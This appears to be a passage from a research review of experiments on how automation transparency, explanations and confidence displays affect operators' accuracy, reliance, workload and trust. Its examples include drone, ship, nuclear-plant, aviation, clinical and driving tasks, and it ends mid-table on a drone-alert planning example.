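Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) studied how transparency and the cost of a wrong decision affected accuracy, speed, workload and how often people checked the advice in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*. A later paper, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, reported the clearest success. Students with the fuller display accepted more of the correct advice and better distinguished correct advice from incorrect. They also made correct decisions faster, reported less workload and trusted the aid more. The experiment did not measure situation awareness.

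In other experiments in the series, only some of these outcomes changed. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* compared high and medium transparency. With high transparency, students took 13.5 seconds to make a correct decision instead of 18.0 and rated their workload at 53.0 out of 100 instead of 57.6. Their trust did not change with transparency but depended on how often the aid was right, with an average rating of 3.14 for the more reliable version and 2.30 for the less reliable one. This is a good result for calibrated trust because a clearer display does not make an unreliable aid more reliable.

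### Is it the explanation or the recommendation?

A student who does better with a recommendation and an explanation might be using the explanation to check the recommendation or to solve the problem without it. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two uses. They gave 142 students no extra information, a medium amount or a high amount. The medium version showed the system's final score for each vehicle on each capability, and the high version also showed how the system had reached that score. Every student did 60 missions without a recommendation and 60 with one, which was right 82.5% of the time.

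In Gegoff and colleagues' study, students given both a recommendation and extra information chose the right vehicle on 91% of missions, significantly more often than students given only the recommendation. The extra information made no significant difference when there was no recommendation, although the researchers had expected it to help most then because students would have more reason to study it.

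The evidence that an explanation works only alongside advice is weak. The proper test is the interaction, which tests whether the benefit is larger in one condition than in the other. It was not significant (p = 0.28), and neither was the overall effect of extra information on accuracy (p = 0.11). The difference appeared only in separate comparisons that Gegoff and colleagues had planned in advance. Such comparisons can easily give a significant result in one condition and a non-significant one in the other when the true benefits are similar.

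The recommendation itself had a clearer effect, raising accuracy from 85% to 89%. Someone who followed every recommendation would have scored only 82.5%, so the students must have rejected many of the wrong ones. The recommendation reduced their scrutiny very slightly. When asked after each mission whether the extra information had been accurate, they answered correctly 93% of the time with a recommendation and 94% without one.

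Extra information affected speed, workload and trust in a different pattern from accuracy. These averages combine missions with and without a recommendation.

| Extra information | Time for a correct decision | Workload (0 to 100) | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 s | 51.3 | Not compared |
| Medium | 19.9 s | 59.3 | 2.14 |
| High | 15.7 s | 52.9 | 2.57 |

Students were slower with extra information than without it, but the high version slowed them much less than the medium one. Gegoff and colleagues attribute this difference to the high version's simple symbols. The high version may also have been easier to check, because students could look for a missing symbol or a wrong number. The medium version gave a final score without showing the calculation, so students who wanted to check it had to repeat the calculation. Some of the delay may also come from the experiment's design,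 because only the students with extra information had to report whether it was accurate.

High information did not make choices significantly more accurate than medium information, but it did make people faster, less burdened and more trusting.

### Letting operators choose, and correcting their trust

If people ignore explanations they did not ask for, they might make better use of ones they request. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 73 and 88 undergraduates. On some missions the display was fixed at low or high transparency, and on others participants could choose the level.

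Participants chose high transparency on 41% of missions, even though choosing it carried no penalty. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 participants never chose it and 12 chose it every time. In the first experiment, participants rated each mission's difficulty before choosing. They gave an average rating of 5.5 out of 10 to the missions for which they then chose high transparency, and 3.9 to the others. Telling participants that a wrong decision would cost more of their bonus did not make them choose high transparency significantly more often.

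Participants' decisions were no more accurate when they could choose the display than when they used either fixed display. In the first experiment, they also rated their workload higher when they could choose, perhaps because choosing added a task to every mission.

The fixed high display did not improve accuracy either, although the group's earlier studies had found that it did. After the first experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues suspected that two features of the design explained the result. Participants could study each mission for six seconds before seeing any advice, and missions with low and high transparency came in a mixed order. The second experiment removed both features, but accuracy still did not improve. The high display did reduce decision times in the study as a whole.

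Participants in the first experiment accepted 92% of correct recommendations with high transparency and 88% with low, but they were no better at telling correct advice from incorrect, as measured by d′. With high transparency, they were more inclined to agree with the aid whether it was right or wrong.

The overall score can hide this. When an aid is right 80% of the time,

accuracy = 0.8 × (share of correct advice accepted) + 0.2 × (share of wrong advice rejected).

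If an automated aid is right 80% of the time, raising the share of its correct advice that people follow from 88% to 92% adds 3.2 percentage points to their overall accuracy. The share of its mistakes that they catch would have to fall by 16 points to cancel that gain. An experimenter who measured only overall accuracy could therefore report an improvement even though people caught fewer of the aid's mistakes, which may be the ones that matter most in a cockpit or a hospital.

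When Tatasciore and colleagues combined this study with the rest of their work on the task, higher fixed transparency did improve accuracy. It also reduced decision time and workload and increased trust. The combined result is stronger evidence than one study that found no effect, but it comes from one research group using very similar displays and participants. If the benefit can appear in some of these studies and not in others, designers of other systems cannot count on it.

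Some of the variation may come from differences among participants. In *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), the fuller display improved accuracy only for people who were good at controlling their attention. An explanation adds reading, and an easily distracted person may not get to the part that matters.

The experiment in *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) varied both transparency and whether participants received a message when their trust in the aid was inappropriate. The message told them to take their time and check the display carefully. Higher transparency improved accuracy, decision time, workload, trust and usability ratings. The message did not improve accuracy, with or without higher transparency.

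That result concerns a general instruction to be careful. A message identifying the specific information a participant had overlooked might help more. Many experiments on this task already provide simpler feedback. Gegoff and colleagues and Tatasciore and colleagues told participants after every mission whether they and the aid had been right. People who get feedback that often can work out on their own how reliable an aid is. Pilots seldom get such feedback after an alert, so a message about what they had overlooked might be more useful in a cockpit, or there might be nothing to base it on.

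### Explaining the aid beforehand

An explanation can come before the advice. Pharmer and colleagues told students at the start which factors an aid called Caskade would take into account. In a simplified simulation of avoiding a collision at sea, each student steered one ship while another approached. Sixteen seconds into each trial, Caskade advised turning left, turning right or staying on course. The student then had eight seconds to stop the simulation and choose.

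The students had learned that a ship giving way should normally turn right and pass behind the other ship, but sometimes a left turn would leave more room. In an earlier experiment by Wickens and colleagues (2020), students often refused Caskade's advice to turn left, and the ships then passed much closer together.

In that experiment, Caskade based its recommendations only on safety and efficiency. Pharmer and colleagues added the collision rules to its algorithm and told students about the change. For each direction, Caskade summed three penalties, each between 0 and 1, and recommended the direction with the smaller total. The following numbers are invented.

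| | Too close a pass | Delay | Breaking the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Turn left | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.3 |

Caskade would recommend a left turn here. The students did not see these totals or know the formula. They knew only that Caskade had taken the rules into account, so if it recommended breaking one, there was presumably a reason.

The 72 psychology students in the first experiment followed 72% of Caskade's correct advice to turn (82% for right turns and 61% for left turns). Pharmer and colleagues conclude that explaining the factors raised compliance, especially with left turns, but there are several reasons to doubt this.

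The study had no control group. The researchers compared their students with those in the earlier experiment, but the algorithm, the instructions and the scoring shown after each trial had all changed. An aid that penalises left turns will recommend one only when the turn's other advantages are large, so its left-turn advice may have looked more sensible even to a student who had skipped the instructions.

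The size of the increase is also uncertain, because Pharmer and colleagues give two sets of figures for the earlier experiment.

| | Advice to turn left | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier experiment, as given in the introduction | 63% | 71% |
| Earlier experiment, as given with the new results | 48% | 66% |
| New experiment, correct advice to turn | 61% | 72% |

Compliance with left-turn advice rose by 13 percentage points compared with the second row, but fell by two compared with the first. The two sets of figures may count different trials, but Pharmer and colleagues do not reconcile them.

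Another encouraging result is that students followed Caskade's wrong recommendations 68% of the time, compared with 85% in the earlier experiment. If they also followed its good advice more often, they were judging the advice better. Each student saw only four wrong recommendations, though, so the 68% figure is less precise than the others.

Pharmer and colleagues also contradict themselves about safety. They say in discussing the first experiment that ships passed at safer distances than before, but in their general discussion they say that distances in the new experiments were no better than in the earlier one. They suggest that Caskade may have been only slightly better than an unaided person, in which case following it more often would not help much. Within the new experiment, students who followed correct advice to turn passed at an average distance of 60.7 pixels on the screen, compared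 with 32.1 for those who rejected it. This difference shows that the advice was good, but it doesn't show that the explanation helped.

### Showing the aid's confidence

Pharmer and colleagues did have a control group in their second experiment. All 56 students received the instructions about the three factors, but only half also saw a percentage beside each recommendation showing Caskade's confidence in it. Caskade was now wrong on eight of the 32 trials that needed a turn, and it was wrong more often when the better direction was hard to judge.

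The ratings had no detectable benefit. Students with the ratings followed 75.3% of the advice, compared with 72.2% for students without them. They also followed more of the wrong advice, 60.6% compared with 51.3%, though this difference was not significant. Passing distances were about the same. Trust was slightly lower with the ratings, at 7.2 out of 10 compared with 8.1, but this difference was not significant either.

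A non-significant difference between two small groups is weak evidence that the ratings had no effect, so Pharmer and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. For overall compliance it was 0.32, which is moderate evidence at best for no effect, since the results were about three times as likely if the ratings had no effect as if they had one.

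The ratings may have failed because of the information they gave people. The table compares the ratings with Caskade's actual performance. The last column is an average over the students who saw the ratings and those who did not.

| Difficulty | Confidence displayed | Recommendations that were correct | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75 to 80% | 9 of 9 | 81% |
| Moderate | 70 to 74% | 8 of 11 | 73% |
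| Hard | 65 to 69% | 7 of 12 | 64% |

The ratings were in the right order but understated how much the aid's accuracy varied. Its true accuracy ranged from 58% to 100%, while the displayed figures ranged only from 65% to 80%. Even a student who saw the lowest rating would have reason to follow the advice, unless they could do better than 65% alone. Reading a rating carefully will not improve a person's decisions if the rating never changes what they should do.

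This may explain why the graded alarms in Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk's simulated chemical plant did help. Red alerts there were right so much more often than yellow ones that the best response was to act on red and ignore yellow. The students also had no other information to use, whereas those in Pharmer's study could watch the ships and judge for themselves.

Students followed Caskade less when the problem was hard, although Pharmer and colleagues had expected them to rely on it more. The researchers attribute this to a loss of trust after students saw it make more mistakes on hard trials. Every trial ended with a score, so students could have learned about these mistakes with or without a rating.

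*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found the same contrast within a single experiment on uninhabited vehicles. Showing people how the aid had reached its recommendation made them more accurate, but showing them whether it was somewhat or highly confident did not. A confidence rating can give operators a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show them where to look. Pharmer and colleagues suggest that drawing the predicted result of each manoeuvre, or simply comparing the passing distances, might work better.

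Their results also show why researchers should not measure trust in place of behaviour, since an explanation that raises trust scores may not change what people do. In the first experiment, the correlation between students' trust in Caskade and how often they followed it was 0.45, so trust accounted for about 20% of the variation in compliance. In the second, it was 0.59 with the ratings and 0.67 without. Even these correlations may be high, because Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens that found no significant correlation across studies.

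### Navigators, control-room crews and pilots

Students are easy to recruit but know little about ships or reactors, and experts may need less explanation or benefit more from it. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 professional navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system that steers a ship to avoid collisions and groundings.

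*Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the thesis that includes this work, reports that transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance but not their mental workload. The thesis treats this as support for showing supervisors the system's reasoning, but it is better evidence about understanding than about decisions. The navigators' task was to interpret what the system was doing, and someone who can explain a planned turn correctly may still not step in when the turn is wrong. The workload result is useful because one of the main worries about displays of this kind was that they would crowd the radar screen. But a supervisor on a real bridge would have other work to do at the same time, so the result may not hold there.

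Nuclear control rooms provide the most realistic evidence. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed operating crews in full-scale simulators. The first two concerned controllers, interlocks and other automation that acts on individual parts of the plant. An interlock blocks an action when conditions make it unsafe. When a valve won't open, the crew may not know whether it is broken or an interlock is holding it shut. If a display shows the interlock's state, the crew can tell which. In both experiments, making this automation visible appeared to improve the crews' performance.

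In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole operating procedures, and a separate display showed what it was doing. The benefits did not appear. According to Rajabiyazdi's summary of the study, disclosure was associated with the worst performance when the automation was most capable, even though crews had a more accurate idea of how far to trust it.

Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in extending the principle from components to automation that acts as an agent. Their experiments cannot establish why the results differed, because several things changed together. The crew went from operating the plant to supervising automation that operated it, and the information moved to a dedicated display. Perhaps a step-by-step account of a procedure is harder to use than the state of a valve because it may give the crew a lot to follow but very little to act on, while the valve's state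 bears on what they do next.

This distinction is fairly encouraging for alerts. An alert criterion is more like an interlock than a procedure, because it is a single rule that the operator can compare with a single reading. But a system that detects a hazard, chooses a response and carries it out is closer to the third experiment.

The least favourable results come from the US Army. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 army aviators perform four tasks at once on a computer. An automated system monitored their workload and took over tasks when they needed relief. The display showed the automation's state and its reasons in some sessions (transparent) and omitted them in others (opaque). The researchers also varied whether the aviator had to agree before the automation took over.

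The transparent display increased the pilots' workload and made them less efficient at handling several tasks at once. They understood the situation and predicted what would happen next better with the opaque display. Transparency alone did not significantly increase trust (p = 0.098), but letting pilots decide when to hand a task over did. Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays by default, with explanations available on demand or in selected phases of flight.

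This contradicts the usual result from the uninhabited-vehicle experiments, where the fuller display often reduced workload, but the two displays served very different purposes. The students in those experiments needed the aid's calculation to choose a vehicle, and had nothing else to attend to. The aviators had four tasks to manage, and reading why the automation was taking over one of them did not help them do the other three.

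## When does an explanation make operators trust a wrong alert?

The main objection to explaining alerts is that explanations may make operators more likely to follow every alert, including the false ones. In Tatasciore and colleagues' first experiment, the fuller display made students slightly more inclined to agree with the aid, whether it was right or wrong. An operator with a convincing reason to believe a false alert may be worse off than one who sees only a warning light.

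Researchers call it over-reliance when people accept incorrect advice and under-reliance when they reject correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. In all three terms, "reliance" includes acting on an alert, which Meyer calls compliance.

### Scoring correct and false alerts separately

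Suppose a nurse receives 100 alerts, of which 40 are correct and 60 are false. The figures below are invented.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on correct alerts | 28 of 40 (70%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Acts on false alerts | 24 of 60 (40%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Overall compliance | 52% | 70% |
| Right decisions | 64 | 58 |

With explanations, the nurse follows many more alerts but makes six fewer right decisions. The nurse is no worse at telling the two kinds of alert apart, since d′ is 0.78 in both columns. What has changed is their willingness to act. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, set out the usual measures for people working with decision aids. Willingness to act is the criterion

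c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)],

where a hit here means acting on a correct alert and a false alarm means acting on a false one. A lower c means a greater readiness to act. It falls from −0.14 to −0.64 in the example, so the explanations have persuaded the nurse without informing them.

Whether persuasion helps depends on how many alerts are correct. If 80 of the 100 alerts had been correct, the same four percentages would have raised the number of right decisions from 68 to 76. The aids used in laboratory experiments are often right about 80% of the time, whereas most hospital alarms call for no action. The same change in behaviour could therefore improve decisions in an experiment but make them worse on a ward.

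Counting right decisions also treats a missed hazard and an unnecessary response as equally bad. In the table, explanations lead the nurse to catch six more real hazards but make 12 more unnecessary trips, which is worthwhile if a missed hazard is more than twice as bad as an unnecessary trip. But a hospital that wants this tradeoff can simply tell nurses to respond to every alert. Similarly, regulators want pilots to follow practically every TCAS command, so an explanation that only persuaded pilots would still serve the regulators' purpose. Such an explanation would not be enough where operators are supposed to choose which alerts to act on.

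*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows that a single accuracy score can hide the difference between cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. On 122 questions where an AI system had low confidence, people were shown the system's two most likely answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the system had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points, which was not significant, on the 76 it got wrong. The average gain over all 122 questions would be about ten points, which looks like a general benefit. Similarly, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* includes a plan to look for diagnoses that matched the AI's incorrect suggestions, as well as to measure doctors' overall accuracy.

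### Telling people why an aid might err

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports the classic evidence for the objection. In its three studies, students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army base, and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with the help of an automated aid.

The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation made them trust and rely on the aid more, even when the trust was unwarranted.

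The extra reliance that follows an explanation is a benefit when the aid is reliable, because the explanation corrects an overreaction to a few visible mistakes. It is unwarranted when the aid is less accurate than the person using it. Suppose a student working alone is right on 80% of slides. Deferring to an aid that is right on 90% gains ten correct answers per 100 slides, but deferring to one that is right on 60% loses 20. A general explanation of why an aid errs, such as that a shadow can have the outline of a man, may be equally true of both aids, so it gives the student no reason to trust either one more. It could still help on a particular slide if the student used it to check for a shadow.

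Telling people how often an aid errs can have a similar effect. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, participants who knew the false-alarm rate of a target-recognition aid trusted it more than those who did not, but they trusted it no less when the rate was high than when it was low. Equal trust in the aid overall may have been reasonable, because the two versions were equally reliable. But when an aid has more false alarms, a smaller share of its alerts would normally be correct, so people who understood the rate should have been warier of those alerts.

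### Heat maps and a biased diagnosis

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) was an early large test of whether explanations protect people from a faulty model. In the study, 457 US clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. For some cases they also saw an AI model's output, and the researchers had deliberately biased some of these outputs. For example, one biased model favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had most influenced the model.

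Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far each kind of help changed that figure.

| | No explanation | Heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps did not significantly change the clinicians' accuracy with the biased model. This result is milder than the objection, since the explanations did no detectable harm. But one of the main reasons for having explanations is to expose a model that relies on the wrong things, and these failed to do that. A heat map shows where the model found its evidence but not what it inferred from it, so a bright patch over the lung is consistent with all three diagnoses.

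### Recent experiments with wrong advice

The strongest recent evidence comes from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 240 people judged used-car prices with the help of an AI system that combined photographs of each car with its specifications. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Some participants saw only the system's combined advice. Others also saw the separate conclusions it drew from the photographs and the specifications, or a written explanation, or both.

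Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed. The advice was therefore no more likely to be correct when they agreed. Participants who could see that the assessments agreed still followed the advice more often. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions, although the researchers had expected the separate assessments to help most in those cases.

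The table compares the plainest display with the one that had both additions. The last two rows apply the measured rates to different shares of correct advice.

| | Combined advice only | Separate assessments and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Accuracy if 75% of advice is correct | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Accuracy if 30% of advice is correct | 51.0% | 48.0% |

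The fuller display improves accuracy when most of the advice is correct, even though people catch fewer of the system's mistakes. At these rates, it would reduce accuracy if fewer than about 47% of recommendations were correct. Many alarm systems are well below that level, though people might respond differently to a system that is wrong so often.

The participants' behaviour was reasonable, because an alert is usually more likely to be correct when two independent sensors agree, and nobody had told them that this system was an exception. The danger in practice is that sources can share a fault. If ice blocks two airspeed sensors at once, their agreement is little evidence that the reading is correct, but a display that shows them agreeing may reassure the crew.

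Written reasons had a clearer effect on how people responded to wrong advice in a study of tutoring. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, labelled each response as effective or not. One kind of explanation gave the AI's reasons in a short text, and another highlighted the relevant words in the tutor's response. Participants judged 20 responses with each display, and the AI's label was wrong on four of them. The figures below are simple averages of the two groups.

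| Display | Wrong answers when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy | Time per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 53% | 71% | 6.9 s |
| Label only | 71% | 72% | 6.4 s |
| Label and written reasons | 77% | 74% | 11.1 s |
| Label and highlighting | 72% | 73% | 11.8 s |
| Label, reasons and highlighting | 78% | 75% | 12.0 s |

Written reasons significantly increased over-reliance (p = 0.004), but highlighting did not. Written reasons also reduced under-reliance, which largely offset the increase, so overall accuracy did not change significantly. Most of the harm came from the label itself, which raised the share of wrong answers on wrongly labeled items from 53% to 71% even without a reason. The items were hard, and people working alone got about half of them wrong. Each participant saw only four wrong labels per display, so individual scores are very coarse.

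When the AI was wrong, the trained tutors answered incorrectly 66% of the time across all the displays, compared with 74% for the online participants. But the tutors were less accurate overall because they also rejected more of the AI's correct labels. Scoring only the cases where the AI was wrong would have made the tutors look like the better judges.

### Why a reason can persuade without informing

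People may treat the existence of a reason as evidence that the alert is correct. Bayes' rule shows when that is justified:

odds that the alert is correct, given the explanation = odds before the explanation × P(explanation | correct alert) / P(explanation | false alert).

If 40% of alerts are correct, the odds that a given alert is correct are 40 to 60 before any explanation. A system that attaches an equally plausible reason to every alert leaves those odds unchanged, so the operator should be no more confident than before. But if a reading far above the threshold accompanies 60% of correct alerts and only 10% of false ones, seeing such a reading multiplies the odds by 6 and raises the chance that the alert is correct to 80%. Without such a reading, the chance falls to about 23%.

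The habit of treating any reason as evidence may come from dealing with people, where it works well. A colleague who can give a reason for a warning is probably more likely to be right than one who can't, partly because someone without a good reason may hesitate or keep quiet. An automated system can produce a fluent reason for every alert, whether or not the alert is right.

A reason can also be accurate and still support the wrong conclusion. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 126 people steered a ship on a screen and tried to identify which of six other ships was hostile. The hostile ship either hunted the player's ship or shadowed it by copying its moves. After five moves, an aid began to highlight the ship with the most moves that fitted a hostile pattern. Half of the participants also saw a line of text giving the reason, for instance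 that Ship 2 had shadowed them on 13 of the last 15 moves.

The aid could wrongly identify an innocent patrol ship as suspicious if a player happened to steer along its route. The ship's count would then rise, and the text would correctly report the count that had caused the error. The player could have tested the suspicion by changing direction to see whether the ship followed, but the text did not suggest this. It also did not give the count for the next most suspicious ship, which might have been almost as high.

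Participants who saw the reason rated their trust in the aid at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 for those who did not, but they were no more accurate. They followed the aid's wrong choices 74% of the time, compared with 68% without the reason, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.39). The experiment therefore does not establish that the reason caused over-reliance. The results better support the claim that a reason can raise trust without helping people find errors. Participants seemed to read the reason, because they took longer over the next move when it first appeared.

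The distinction between reasons and evidence also appears in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Participants reported relying on an AI system more if they made more use of its explanations, and less if they made more use of the underlying evidence. The correlation for explanations was only 0.26, and it doesn't show whether the use or the reliance came first. People who already trust a system may see little point in looking at the evidence.

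### Is the alert cheaper to check?

Defenders of explanation reply that it helps when it makes checking an answer easier than working it out again. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the system's answer. On this view, a faithful account of the system's reasoning does not help the decision maker unless it also exposes mistakes.

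Checking has to be worth the effort. Suppose a nurse can either respond to an alert at once or check it first, and that the check never leads them to dismiss a real hazard. The check saves time on average if

t < e × q × H,

where t is the time it takes, e is the probability that the alert is false, q is the chance that the check will reveal this, and H is the time lost on an unnecessary response. If 60% of alerts are false, a check catches half of those, and an unnecessary response takes 60 seconds, the nurse should be willing to spend up to 18 seconds checking. An explanation that cuts the check from 30 seconds to ten therefore makes it worthwhile. But if the same explanation also convinces the nurse that only 20% of alerts are false, the limit falls to six seconds, and they will not check after all. An explanation can therefore make checking easier and still lead to less of it.

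*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies of how effort affects over-reliance. The 731 participants tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. An explanation could mark the AI's chosen route, and following a marked route through a large maze is much easier than searching for one. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard, but not when people could easily solve it themselves. Over-reliance also depended on how hard the explanation was to use and how much money participants could earn for a correct answer. These results suggest that people often accept wrong advice because checking it takes more effort than they think it is worth.

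Gegoff and colleagues' results fit this account, because students reached correct decisions faster when a missing symbol let them spot an omission. Mishra and colleagues also cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less specifically on incorrect answers. A contradiction is easy to notice and, unlike a fluent reason, is more likely to appear when something is wrong.

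The tutoring study shows how an explanation can fail this test. People needed about seven seconds to judge a response without any AI and at least 11 seconds with an explanation, so reading and checking the explanation could not have saved effort. In Patton and colleagues' experiment, the reason described behaviour that people could already recognise. Once they had picked the right ship, they identified its behaviour correctly 93% of the time, with or without the reason. They needed help deciding whether the aid had highlighted the right ship.

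More precise evidence does not guarantee that people will use it well. Bartlett and McCarley asked people to judge whether blue or orange dots were more common in an image, with an aid that was right 93% of the time. In some experiments the aid also showed the strength of its evidence. People distinguished the images about as well with this addition as without it, and far less well than they could have by combining their own judgement with the aid's in the best way.

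Fok and Weld also point out that for most decisions, unlike mazes, no explanation would make the answer easy to verify. This applies to many alerts, because a faulty reading can produce both a false alert and its explanation. If a heart monitor sounds because an electrode has come loose, displaying a heart rate of 190 only repeats the error. A message that the electrode's signal is poor gives the nurse something to check at the bedside.

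Mishra and colleagues suggest showing a system's separate assessments only when they conflict, stating what a conflict means for the system's reliability, and explaining the conflict instead of giving the case for each side. In an alerting system, this would avoid reassuring the operator every time two sources agreed. It would also show the operator which alerts to check, if conflicts are more common among false alerts than true ones.

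## How much explanation fits into the time available?

Operators can use an explanation only if they have time to understand it before the hazard arrives. The navigator in the ship example had 15 minutes before the closest approach, long enough to read every layer of the display and radio the other ship. A TCAS command comes only 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, according to the UK CAA training guidance.

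### A budget in seconds

Mumaw divides the response to an alert into five steps. The operator has to notice that something has changed, understand what it is, identify the right actions, decide which is most urgent and carry them out. If an explanation has to come before the action, the time left for it is

time for explanation = warning time − time to notice − time to decide and start − time the manoeuvre needs.

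Suppose TCAS commands a climb 15 seconds before the closest approach, and the other aircraft would otherwise pass 100 feet below. At low altitude TCAS aims for a vertical separation of about 300 feet, so the pilot has to gain 200 feet. That takes 9.6 seconds if the pilot pulls up at a quarter of g and then climbs at 1,500 feet per minute, so the pilot must start within 5.4 seconds of the command. If noticing the command takes one second, and deciding and moving the controls takes two, 2.4 seconds remain for an explanation.

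*Timing the Message* (Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues, 2025) uses a figure of about 0.3 seconds per word to plan spoken warnings. At that rate, the pilot has time for eight words. A pilot who waited for a 15-word explanation to finish would start about two seconds late and lose about 50 feet of separation.

Putting the instruction first can save some of this time, because people can start to act before a message ends. One of Hsu and colleagues' examples is "Shift right, car merging from the left side". The driver knows what to do after two words, or 0.6 seconds, and can hear the reason while steering. If the reason came first, the driver would wait 2.4 seconds for the full instruction. At 70 miles per hour, the car would travel an extra 56 metres in that time.

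Hsu and colleagues point out that a driver who hears only "Slow down!", without a reason, may brake too hard and be hit from behind. They trained a system to choose what to say and when, and tested it on simulated driving, piloting and cooking tasks. It raised success rates by over 40% compared with methods that ignored delays. But the people were simulated too, and a language model had estimated how much a listener would understand after each word, so the result still needs testing on real drivers.

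### Decisions in 25 seconds and in 12

Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an automated aid's advice on which of two uninhabited vehicles to choose. With 12 seconds, participants used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. A more transparent display improved accuracy and raised ratings of trust and usability, but it did not reduce the harm done by time pressure.

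An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose that people with the basic display are right 80% of the time when they have 25 seconds and 74% when they have 12. If the fuller display adds five points at each time limit, they are right 85% and 79% of the time. The fuller display improves accuracy at both limits, but accuracy is still six points lower at 12 seconds than at 25.

Tatasciore and Loft think time pressure affects how people process the extra information. In other experiments on this task, students took between 13.5 and 20 seconds on average to reach a correct decision, so a 12-second limit would have given many of them too little time. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore and colleagues, adds that transparency does not seem to offset the disadvantage of having other work to do at the same time. A pilot responding to an alert is often both short of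 time and busy with other tasks.

According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants in the 25-second and 12-second experiment became better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Their accuracy improved more from accepting correct advice than from rejecting incorrect advice, and they also became more inclined to agree with the aid.

Time pressure can make people rely more on advice, even when it comes without an explanation. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then answered again. The system's advice improved their accuracy most when they had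 seen the photographs only briefly. But they still did worse than the system alone, and its wrong answers made them less accurate at every viewing time.

It is sensible for someone who has only glimpsed the evidence to rely more on a good system, but that person is then less likely to catch its mistakes. Each participant saw only two wrong answers at each viewing time, so the experiment can't measure precisely how much worse this problem gets under time pressure.

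### Leaving out what the operator already knows

When time is short, a system could save some by leaving out what the operator already knows. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested this in *Must AI Spell It Out?* with 114 people who watched four simulated drones. The screen showed 24 changing numbers, giving each drone's battery level, altitude, wind speed, rotor status, distance and no-fly-zone status. In each 17-second scene, three or four of these numbers reached a critical value, and participants had to click on them. Nothing on the screen changed colour, so they had to read the numbers or listen to a voice assistant.

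Before each scene, a briefing told participants about roughly 75% or roughly 30% of the coming problems. Half of the participants had a standard assistant, which described each problem in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of time. The others had a planner that could leave out part of a description. For example, it could say "battery low" instead of "drone 3, battery low" to someone whose briefing had mentioned drone 3's battery.

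The planner works from a model of the listener, taken from the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical account of how people choose and interpret words. The model gives the probability that someone who hears the alert u will think of the problem p:

L(p | u) ∝ S(u | p) × P(p).

P(p) is how strongly the listener already expects the problem, and S(u | p) is how likely a speaker would be to use those words for it. The planner then prefers the alert with the highest value of

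log L(p | u) − C(u),

where C is the cost of saying it. Suppose drone 3's battery is low. A listener whose briefing mentioned it gives it a probability of 0.85 on hearing "battery low", while one who knows nothing gives each of the four drones 0.25. Suppose also that the short alert costs 0.8 and the full one 1.2.

| Listener | "Battery low" | "Drone 3, battery low" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
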